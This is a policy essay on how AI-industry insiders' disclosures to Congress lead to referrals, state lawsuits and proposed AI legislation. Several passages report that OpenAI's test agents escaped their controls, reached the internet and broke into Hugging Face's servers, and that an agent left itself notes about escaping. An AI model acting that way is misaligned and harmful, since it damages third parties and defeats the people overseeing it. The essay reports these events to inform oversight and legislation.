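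Whom an insider tells first can affect whether they qualify for an SEC award. The SEC pays awards only when a case results in more than $1 million in sanctions, and only to people who volunteer their information. In a court filing, *Exhibits to Doe Application for Extension to File Cert* (2026), a man identified as John Doe describes telling the news media about misconduct at a large company. Congress and the SEC then contacted him, and he answered their questions. The SEC won its case but refused him an award because he had filed his own submission only after it contacted him.

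Under the SEC's rules, a question from a congressional investigation can cause the same problem. But an insider who goes to Congress voluntarily can send the same information to the SEC within 120 days and keep the date of the disclosure to Congress. Filing with the SEC first is probably safer. The agency accepts anonymous submissions, though an anonymous person needs a lawyer to qualify for an award.

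### The Meta referral

On 22 November 2025, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley urged the FTC and SEC to investigate Meta over scam advertising and bring enforcement actions if appropriate (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2025). They sent their letter 16 days after Reuters reported on leaked internal documents.

The documents suggested that Meta knew a good deal about the problem. Employees had estimated that Meta's platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States. The company had limited how much revenue its anti-fraud team could give up, and it banned advertisers only when its software rated them almost certain to be committing fraud. It had budgeted for penalties of up to $1 billion, while high-risk ads brought in $7 billion a year.

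Some of the senators' other figures were less reliable. They wrote that scam ads had earned Meta $16 billion in a year, but Reuters had reported that this estimate also covered ads for banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. The senators also suggested that Meta was responsible for more than $50 billion in fraud losses, which they calculated by taking a third of the FTC's $158.3 billion estimate of total losses. That assumes scams on Meta's platforms cost victims as much on average as all other fraud.

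The senators' own search of Meta's public advertising library was more useful. They listed the account numbers behind apparent scams and kept copies of the pages for the FTC, so an investigator could check those examples without the leaked documents or the leaker. Staff handling a disclosure from an AI company could similarly test the public version of a model for the weakness the insider described.

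Blumenthal and Hawley wrote as individual senators, and neither agency had to reply. Agencies are still likely to take a referral signed by a Democrat and a Republican more seriously than one from a single party. This will matter in 2027, when Democratic chairs will be writing to agencies run by Trump's appointees. In early 2026 all three members of the SEC were Republicans.

### Pressure and publicity

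Members of Congress can press an agency to open an investigation, but they have to be more careful once the agency is judging a case. The FTC, for example, sometimes brings a case before its own administrative judge, and its commissioners decide any appeal.

In the 1950s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was deciding whether the flour company Pillsbury had broken antitrust law by buying two competitors. The commissioners issued a preliminary ruling that some senators disliked. At hearings in 1955, the senators questioned the FTC's chairman and several colleagues at length about their reasoning and told them they had misread the law. The FTC later ordered Pillsbury to sell the businesses.

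A federal appeals court threw out that order in *Pillsbury v. FTC* (1966). It held that the senators, in trying to make the FTC tougher on Pillsbury, had interfered with the commissioners' thinking in a pending case and so deprived the company of a fair hearing. The appearance of bias was enough, so the court did not have to find that any commissioner had changed his mind.

If the FTC brought an administrative case against OpenAI over its safety claims, a Senate chair should therefore not ask the commissioners how they intended to rule. The chair could still ask whether the FTC had enough engineers, or question OpenAI's executives about the same events. *Pillsbury* would matter less if the FTC sued in federal court, where an independent judge would decide the case.

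Publicity creates different problems for prosecutors. A company that reads about a referral may start preparing its defense before investigators have questioned anyone. Witnesses who have talked to Congress may contradict themselves later, and the defense can use any inconsistency. By December 2022 the Justice Department had asked the House committee on the Capitol attack for its interview transcripts, but the committee had not released them all, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Jan. 6 committee's criminal referrals*. Uncertainty about when the transcripts would be released had already helped delay the trial of leaders of the Proud Boys, a far-right group involved in the attack.

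In 2008 the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens told a House committee that he had never used performance-enhancing drugs. The committee's chair and ranking member referred him to the Justice Department, apparently without a committee vote, according to Point of Order's *What exactly is a congressional criminal referral* (2022). His first trial ended in a mistrial in 2011 after prosecutors played a video of the hearing in which a congressman mentioned evidence the judge had excluded, and a second jury acquitted him.

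When an insider has evidence of a crime, a private referral is usually the better first step. The committee should send a preservation request at about the same time and ask prosecutors which witnesses not to interview. It can still publish its evidence later if prosecutors do nothing. Going public immediately makes more sense when people are in danger now or the company has already announced the incident, as OpenAI had.

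### Who acted on the Hugging Face break-in

No member of Congress appears to have publicly referred OpenAI to the Justice Department over the break-in, though a private referral is possible. The public letters asked OpenAI for information.

State officials acted quickly. In early August 2026, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its records of the attack and warning that the company might have violated state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Their demand covered notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Alabama, which had joined the letter, issued its subpoena three weeks later.

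The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November, it sued OpenAI's business arm, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in a state court in San Francisco. The suit accuses them of misleading the public about safety and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Bonta's investigators also seem to have obtained a figure that Congress lacked. Greg Casar had complained in September that OpenAI would not count its earlier incidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, although it had told the public about only 27 of those cases. OpenAI may dispute what counts as losing control, and no court has tested the allegation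 yet, but the gap is large enough that Casar should ask about it.

California does not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, because its Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices even when a company didn't mean to deceive anyone. Bonta also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, an interference with rights the public shares. That claim could cover a danger that no specific statute mentions, but it is less certain to succeed. In 2017, a California appeals court used nuisance law to hold paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint they knew was hazardous. OpenAI can argue that its tests were experiments, not a product placed in people's homes.

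The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $3.5 million, a negligible sum for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement as a separate violation could produce a far larger total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted thousands of individual communications.

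Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and change how it operates. Such a court order probably matters more than the fine, because OpenAI could face contempt of court if it disobeyed. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards.

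There is no public evidence that Congress prompted the suit. Bonta had already helped approve OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, under a binding agreement that included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". His investigation was public weeks before The New York Times reported the two employees' warnings, so those warnings did not start it, though they may have helped him decide what to ask for.

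Other states had sued OpenAI before California did, but those suits were over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's suit in June named Sam Altman personally and sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight states had suits pending when California sued.

The European Commission, which enforces EU law, may be next. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Casar had received similar published reports and could only write again. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, even if the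 company was only negligent.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide sales for breaking the Act's rules on powerful models. Nothing reported connects these plans to Congress either.

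The Commission's case is far from certain, because the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Officials reportedly think they can treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such a failure.

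## Turning a disclosure into law

American officials who want to punish a failed AI test have even less legal authority than the European Commission, because Congress has passed no general law on the safety of powerful models. Paul Ohm, the law professor who testified at Josh Hawley's September hearing, said existing law does not require AI companies to report hacks of their most advanced models (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). California requires reports of some serious incidents, so the gap is mainly federal. An insider can show Congress that such a gap exists, but Congress would have to pass a new statute to close it.

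### From a gap to a bill

Suppose an engineer tells a senator that a company's AI agents reached the internet during a test and that nobody outside the company heard about it. The senator's staff first have to decide what the law lacks. Congress could require companies to isolate such tests, require them to report escapes, or protect the engineer from being fired. Each of these is a different law and would probably have a different enforcer.

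Staff then explain what they want to the Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers write the text. The House has a similar office. An insider can help a lot with definitions, because a lawyer who has never seen an agent test may not realize how often problems start during one.

Once a member introduces the bill, the chamber's presiding officer refers it to a committee based on its main subject, usually on the parliamentarian's advice. Chuck Grassley's AI whistleblower bill concerns employment, so it went to the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee instead, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill.

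The committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. Most bills never get one. The Judiciary Committee held one for Sen. Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. It approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 while parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). His bill on testing advanced models has been pending in the Commerce Committee since September 2025.

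A committee's approval only makes a bill eligible for a vote of the whole chamber. In the House, the majority's leaders choose which bills come up. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled in September that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess that lasted past the election. Members can force a vote without the Speaker's consent if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. They did this in November 2025 for a bill to release the Justice Department's Epstein files, and President Trump signed it into law a week after the last signature.

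Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so Democrats will still need at least four Republican votes next year. Both chambers must then pass identical text and send it to the President to sign or veto.

In the last full Congress, which ended in January 2025, members introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, and 274 of them, less than 2 percent, became law. That rate makes Congress look less productive than it is, because members introduce some bills mainly for publicity, and leaders often fold the text of one bill into another. A bill is also much more likely to pass if its sponsor chairs the committee that handles it. Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which handled his Take It Down Act. The act, which made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, became law in May 2025.

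### Attaching it to a larger bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than six decades, so members often try to attach stalled proposals to it, including some with little connection to defense. Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) reported that last year's bill included survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers.

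A proposal attached to a larger bill can skip its own markup and floor vote, but it still needs the consent of the leaders who assemble the final text, and they can drop it at the last minute. It also competes with other proposals for a place in the bill. For example, senators tried to add an AI exemption from antitrust law to the 2026 defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

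Congress can also legislate through spending bills, which it must pass to keep many government offices open. It could use one to bar agencies from buying models from a company that conceals escapes. Such conditions usually last a year and affect only the company's business with the federal government. But leaders sometimes add whole statutes to a spending package. The foreign aid package Congress passed in April 2024 included a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned.

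### Why a new law rarely reaches the conduct that prompted it

The Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws, known as ex post facto laws, including those that increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed. If Congress created a new AI crime in March 2027, prosecutors could apply it to a new breakout by OpenAI's agents in April, but not to anyone at the company for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

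Since *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the Supreme Court has applied the ban on ex post facto laws only to criminal punishment, so Congress has more freedom to impose civil liability for past conduct. But under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), judges assume that a new law does not create liability for earlier conduct unless Congress clearly said that it does.

The Supreme Court can block a law even when Congress explicitly makes it retroactive. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Court let Congress make coal companies pay benefits to disabled miners who had left the industry before the law existed. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it blocked Congress from making a company pay for retired miners' health care three decades after the company had left coal mining. A modest charge on OpenAI to cover Hugging Face's losses would look more like *Turner Elkhorn*. It would also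 come late, since Hugging Face can already sue.

Grassley's whistleblower bill does not expressly cover earlier dismissals, so it would probably not restore the jobs of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. But it would protect former employees, so if it became law and one of the three then gave evidence to Congress, OpenAI could not lawfully blacklist that person for doing so.

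### Could Congress write a law about OpenAI alone?

A bill of attainder is a law that singles out a person or group and punishes them without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down part of a spending law that cut off the pay of three named government employees whom a House committee considered subversive.

A law is not invalid merely because it names someone. After Richard Nixon resigned, Congress passed a law that put his presidential papers in the government's custody. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), calling him "a legitimate class of one" because only his papers were at risk of destruction. Judges ask whether the law resembles a historical punishment, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether legislators meant to punish.

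The Supreme Court has not decided whether the ban on bills of attainder protects companies, but lower courts have assumed it does. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a New York law that stopped one utility, Consolidated Edison, from charging customers for the costs of a nuclear plant outage. The legislature had blamed the company for the outage and chosen the penalty itself. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a defense bill provision banning the Russian company Kaspersky's software from federal computers, because Congress was protecting government networks from a future threat. The same court rejected TikTok's attainder claim in 2024.

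A bill would very probably fail, for the reason New York's law did, if it named OpenAI, fined it $1 billion and barred it from testing hacking skills for two years because of what its agents did in July. Congress would have a much better chance with a bill that named OpenAI but only kept its models off federal networks until someone had inspected the company's test environment, since the government could rely on the Kaspersky decision.

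A general rule would be safer still, such as requiring an independent check before any company runs 10,000 agents in one hacking test, roughly the number OpenAI launched. Even if only OpenAI now runs tests that large, it could avoid the rule by running smaller ones, and a competitor that expanded its testing would have to comply. A punitive bill would not get the same protection by replacing OpenAI's name with "any company whose agents entered Hugging Face's servers in July 2026". A judge would treat that phrase as OpenAI's name because it describes a past event that permanently limits the bill to OpenAI.

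### The main bills

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The five bills below respond to problems that insiders have described, but not all of them began with an insider.

| Bill | Problem it addresses | What it would require | Who would enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
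|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (Grassley) | Companies can punish staff who report legal but dangerous conduct | No retaliation for reports to Congress, regulators or managers | Labor Department and federal courts | In a Senate committee since May 2025; also proposed as a defense bill amendment |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Companies mostly judge the safety of their own models | Participation in government testing before release | Energy Department runs the tests; the bill does not say who imposes the fines | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
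| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Anti-hacking law depends on human intent | Reasonable safeguards against hacking by agents | Justice Department and state attorneys general | Introduced around 1 October 2026; no vote reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | A company may be unable or unwilling to stop a dangerous model | Ability to shut models down; incident reports within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July 2026; no vote reported |
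| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Companies are trying to build systems they may not control | A permanent ban on superintelligence; a pause on advanced AI until rules exist | A new federal agency | Announced in September 2026; no vote reported |

Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill is weaker than it first looks. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to join an Energy Department program and hand over their code, training data or model weights on request. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it. A company that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

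But the bill doesn't require the model to pass. A company that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly, and the department would send the company a report. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules to Congress, which could include licensing, and the program would end after seven years. So the bill would mainly collect evidence for a later law. That is still useful, because the department could demand information about an unreleased model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

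Hawley's liability bill, written with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, addresses the problem of intent that makes hacking charges against OpenAI so difficult. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the two senators had introduced the bill. According to 葉, it would amend the federal anti-hacking statute to make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that their agents could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. People who deploy an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage. Murphy suggested that executives could go to jail.

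Under such a law, emails like those the two OpenAI employees sent to executives would matter much more. The company was testing its agents' hacking skills, so it would struggle to deny knowing that they had some. A trial would focus on whether its precautions were reasonable, and a written warning that monitoring was inadequate would be strong evidence that they were not. Critics could object that it is harsh to imprison people for something they should have known but didn't, and the criminal half of the bill may need a higher standard to pass.

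Other members would rely on private lawsuits. Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would let people sue over harm from defective AI systems much as they can with other products (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*). In October, Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Some lawyers think courts can already do much of this, but the law professor Ryan Calo thinks they are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

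The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the government the most direct control over a model that is already running. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to suspend or shut down a system after a serious incident. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day. The bill would cover any company that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from very expensive AI systems, a general criterion that few companies now meet.

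Lieu said in August that rogue agents' hacks made the bill urgent (Rep. Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)), but it might not have applied to the worst of them, the Hugging Face break-in. The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began as a structured test. The government could argue that a test stops being one when the agents attack somebody else's servers, but OpenAI would have a reasonable argument that the exemption still applied. The bill's text is dated 13 July, ten days before Lieu introduced it, so its drafters may not have known about the attack.

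The exception has a sensible purpose, since companies should not have to report every odd result from a test designed to produce them. It would work better if it ended once a model got outside the test environment. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent was reaching the internet. Under the bill with that change, OpenAI would have had to report this within 15 days, by about mid-June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

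Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go much further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator sets safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Sanders's office. MeriTalk reported that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency and that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, though the announcement that day called it "forthcoming".

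*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Sanders's office, is the only one of the five that directly addresses the researcher Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. But its definition of superintelligence needs revision. It partly covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and a court could decide that some models already on sale meet that test. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is narrower because it also requires that a system be able to work on its own for long periods and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.

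### The whistleblower bill

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on such agreements. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the bill to these complaints.

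Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties, and a companion bill followed in the House the same day (AIP, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*). Congress has often written whistleblower laws for a single industry, including nuclear energy in 1978 and later the airlines (Princeton CITP, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*).

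The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) protects current and former employees and contractors who report a federal violation or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model. Whistleblowers need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists, and they can report it to any member of Congress, a regulator, law enforcement or a manager.

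Someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and their legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or send the dispute to private arbitration first.

The bill would protect the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring, provided they reasonably believed there was a specific danger, but it would not cover Coxon's posts on X, because the public is not on its list of recipients. It is less clear whether the bill would cover Tomek Korbak's conversations with the outside evaluator METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate, so Korbak could argue that METR's staff were working for the company and had authority to look into misconduct, which the bill's wording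 arguably covers. OpenAI would reply that an independent nonprofit does not work for it.

The bill might not have protected Kokotajlo's equity. It forbids a company to punish someone for making a protected report, but OpenAI had threatened his equity because he would not sign a contract. If he had signed, the bill would still have protected him for reporting to Congress, though not for talking to a newspaper.

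Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal so far but say it does not yet address all the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. The text supports that criticism, since it offers no financial award like the SEC's and sets up no government office with the expertise to receive a technical report. It also protects only a "lawful act", so a company could argue that an insider who copied files broke the law. Adding protection for talks with outside evaluators seems the most urgent change, because evaluators know so much about unreleased models. An award would be harder to arrange, because the SEC pays its awards from the penalties it collects and no federal agency collects penalties for unsafe AI.

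Companies could fairly object that disclosures to the press might expose trade secrets or a working method of attack. Congress could address this objection by protecting public disclosure only after an official body has had time to act, as European Union law does.

The bill seems to have stalled for lack of active support in committee rather than because of open opposition. LawAI judged it favorably and noted that even some commentators usually wary of regulation had welcomed similar protections in California. But only one of the 23 members of the committee that holds it had cosponsored it by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, so a chair with limited time had little reason to pick it over other bills. A month later, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed no hearing or other committee activity.

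In June Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same text to the defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. By early December there appeared to be no public record of a vote on the amendment. If the final defense bill omits it, the proposal will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January, and someone will have to reintroduce it.

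Its prospects should then improve somewhat. Brian Schatz, an original sponsor, will be the Senate's majority whip, and a Democrat will chair the committee. Grassley's support will still matter, because he can help find the Republican votes that Democrats lack.

### The case against new rules

Republican leaders mainly argue that regulation would help China. Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". According to Solender, Trump wrote that strict rules would bankrupt the industry, called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and said that President Xi Jinping would not hinder Chinese AI.

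This argument is strong against the Sanders and Casar pause, because American companies would stop and Chinese companies would have an obvious incentive to catch up. The sponsors also want the United States to seek international agreements, but the pause would start without them. The argument is much weaker against the whistleblower bill, which does not slow anyone's research. The bill might even help the United States stay ahead, since it protects people who report that a model would be easy to steal.

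Cost is a better objection to the testing bill. Lieu's bill exempts companies with less than $500 million in AI revenue, but Hawley and Blumenthal's has no such exemption, so a small laboratory that trained one very large model would face the same minimum fine as OpenAI. Collecting several companies' model weights in one government program would also create an attractive target for spies. The department could reduce that risk by testing models on the companies' own computers, which the bill doesn't forbid.

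Opponents also point out that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe with much confidence. Rules written now may guard against the wrong danger, and a threshold based on computing power may soon miss capable models that need less of it. These are good reasons to keep detailed technical rules out of a statute, but not to oppose incident reports, independent tests or whistleblower protection, which would supply the missing information. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lets the Energy Department propose a new threshold, although Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

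### Should federal law override the states?

Many companies and their supporters in Congress would accept some federal rules if those rules preempted, or replaced, state ones. Legislators in all 50 states proposed AI laws in 2025, and 38 states enacted about 100 measures between them, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest state may in effect set policy for the rest.

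Congress has found it hard to settle whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those state laws. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had promoted the ban in the House, then worked with Trahan on a milder version. In June 2026 they published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

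The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and how they handle serious incidents. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Obernolte said a clear federal framework would promote innovation and protect Americans. Trahan's office argued that rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers belong at the federal level, and said state attorneys general could still enforce them.

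Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that states have protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled, and that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control, but said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it overrides.

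The response to Hugging Face supports Carson's point about speed. State attorneys general issued subpoenas and California sued while members of Congress were still waiting for answers to letters. California's suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it might survive the draft's preemption clause. But OpenAI could argue that a court order about how it tests unreleased models would regulate their development.

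Advocates of preemption have a stronger case on whistleblowing, where state law is uneven. California's SB 53 protects safety warnings only when the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Grassley's "substantial and specific danger" standard is much easier to meet and would apply in every state. But Congress could add a better federal law without canceling California's. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and a whistleblower law could do the same.

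Democrats may still have to accept some preemption in 2027 to win over Senate Republicans and Trump. If they do, the three-year limit is worth fighting for, because it would give companies a single set of rules for a while and then force Congress to review whether those rules work. Insiders should also check that any law that cancels SB 53 contains Grassley's protections. Without them, a Californian engineer could have less protection than before.

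## Influence without enforcement power

A bill can change what companies do without becoming law. In December 1993 Senators Joe Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a televised hearing on violent video games. Within about a week Toys "R" Us had stopped selling *Night Trap*, one of the games they criticized. The next year Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission. Congress never passed it, but that same year the industry set up the ratings board that still labels games.

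By holding the hearing, the senators used agenda-setting power, the ability to decide which problems get public and official attention. Lieberman also used his bill as a threat, since he meant to press it if the industry did not rate its own games. Convincing game makers that gore harms children would have been persuasion. There was no enforcement, because no law required anyone to rate a game.

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy. Kingdon concluded that problems, proposals and political circumstances develop largely separately, and that policy tends to change when someone brings them together during a brief opportunity, or "policy window". An insider's disclosure can identify a problem but rarely includes a proposal for fixing it, so members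 of Congress often respond with a bill they had already written.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why long quiet periods in policy end suddenly. They described how officials and legislators who favored nuclear power, including the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, controlled policy on it for years. They lost control after news coverage turned critical and opponents took their case to other committees, the courts and the states. An engineer whose managers have ignored a warning can do something similar by going to Congress, where those managers don't decide what gets discussed.

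### How attention changes a company's conduct

Companies may change their behavior because they expect a law or an investigation. Two weeks after the 2026 election, the law firm WilmerHale published *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), which advised AI companies to review their past dealings with government, check how they keep documents and prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. The paper is partly an advertisement, because the firm sells this kind of help. But AI executives were apparently worried. A month before the election, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress.

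Members can also influence what regulators work on, since Congress sets their budgets and the Senate confirms their leaders. In 1983 Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found that the mix of cases the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursued tracked the political views of the senators who oversaw it. Presidents control the commission more tightly today, so a Democratic committee chair in 2027 may have less influence than those senators did.

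Investors are harder to predict. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The prospectus also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors undeterred by that warning are unlikely to sell because a senator repeats it. They may care more about a specific cost that an inquiry uncovers, such as a likely lawsuit or a delayed model.

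Customers can act quickly, as Toys "R" Us did, and staff may have even more influence because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew it. Congress played no obvious part in this. A hearing could help employees in a similar dispute by showing them that people at other companies share their worries.

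These pressures usually arrive together, so it is hard to tell how much Congress contributed. The order of events helps a little, because anything a company did before lawmakers sent a letter cannot have been a response to it.

### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Hawley opened an investigation the next day. In his announcement, reproduced in Sun Times News' *Hawley launches investigation into Meta*, he complained that Meta had retracted the passages "only after" getting caught. Congress therefore played no part in the company's first and most obvious correction.

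| Date | Event | Congress's part |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Meta deletes the passages about romance with children | None; Reuters had asked about them |
| 15 August | Hawley opens an investigation of Meta | Caused it |
| 29 August | Meta says it is training its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | May have contributed |
| 11 September | The FTC orders seven companies to explain how they protect children from chatbot harms | Preceded it; may have contributed |
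| 16 September | OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages, hours before parents testify to Hawley's subcommittee | Probably affected the timing |
| 18 September | Hawley requests documents from five companies | Caused it |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches parental controls | Preceded it; OpenAI had announced them on 2 September, a week after a family sued |
| 28 October | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act | Caused it |
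| 29 October | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for minors | Probably contributed |

The hearing's clearest effect was to help widen Congress's own investigation from Meta to other chatbot companies. The leaked rules concerned Meta, but the parents who testified described harm involving other companies' chatbots. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap that "recent testimony has expanded the investigation's scope", according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

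The letters gave the companies until 17 October and offered to discuss a confidentiality agreement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025) reported that Hawley "demanded" the documents, but he had not issued subpoenas. Mark Zuckerberg had already turned down an invitation to testify.

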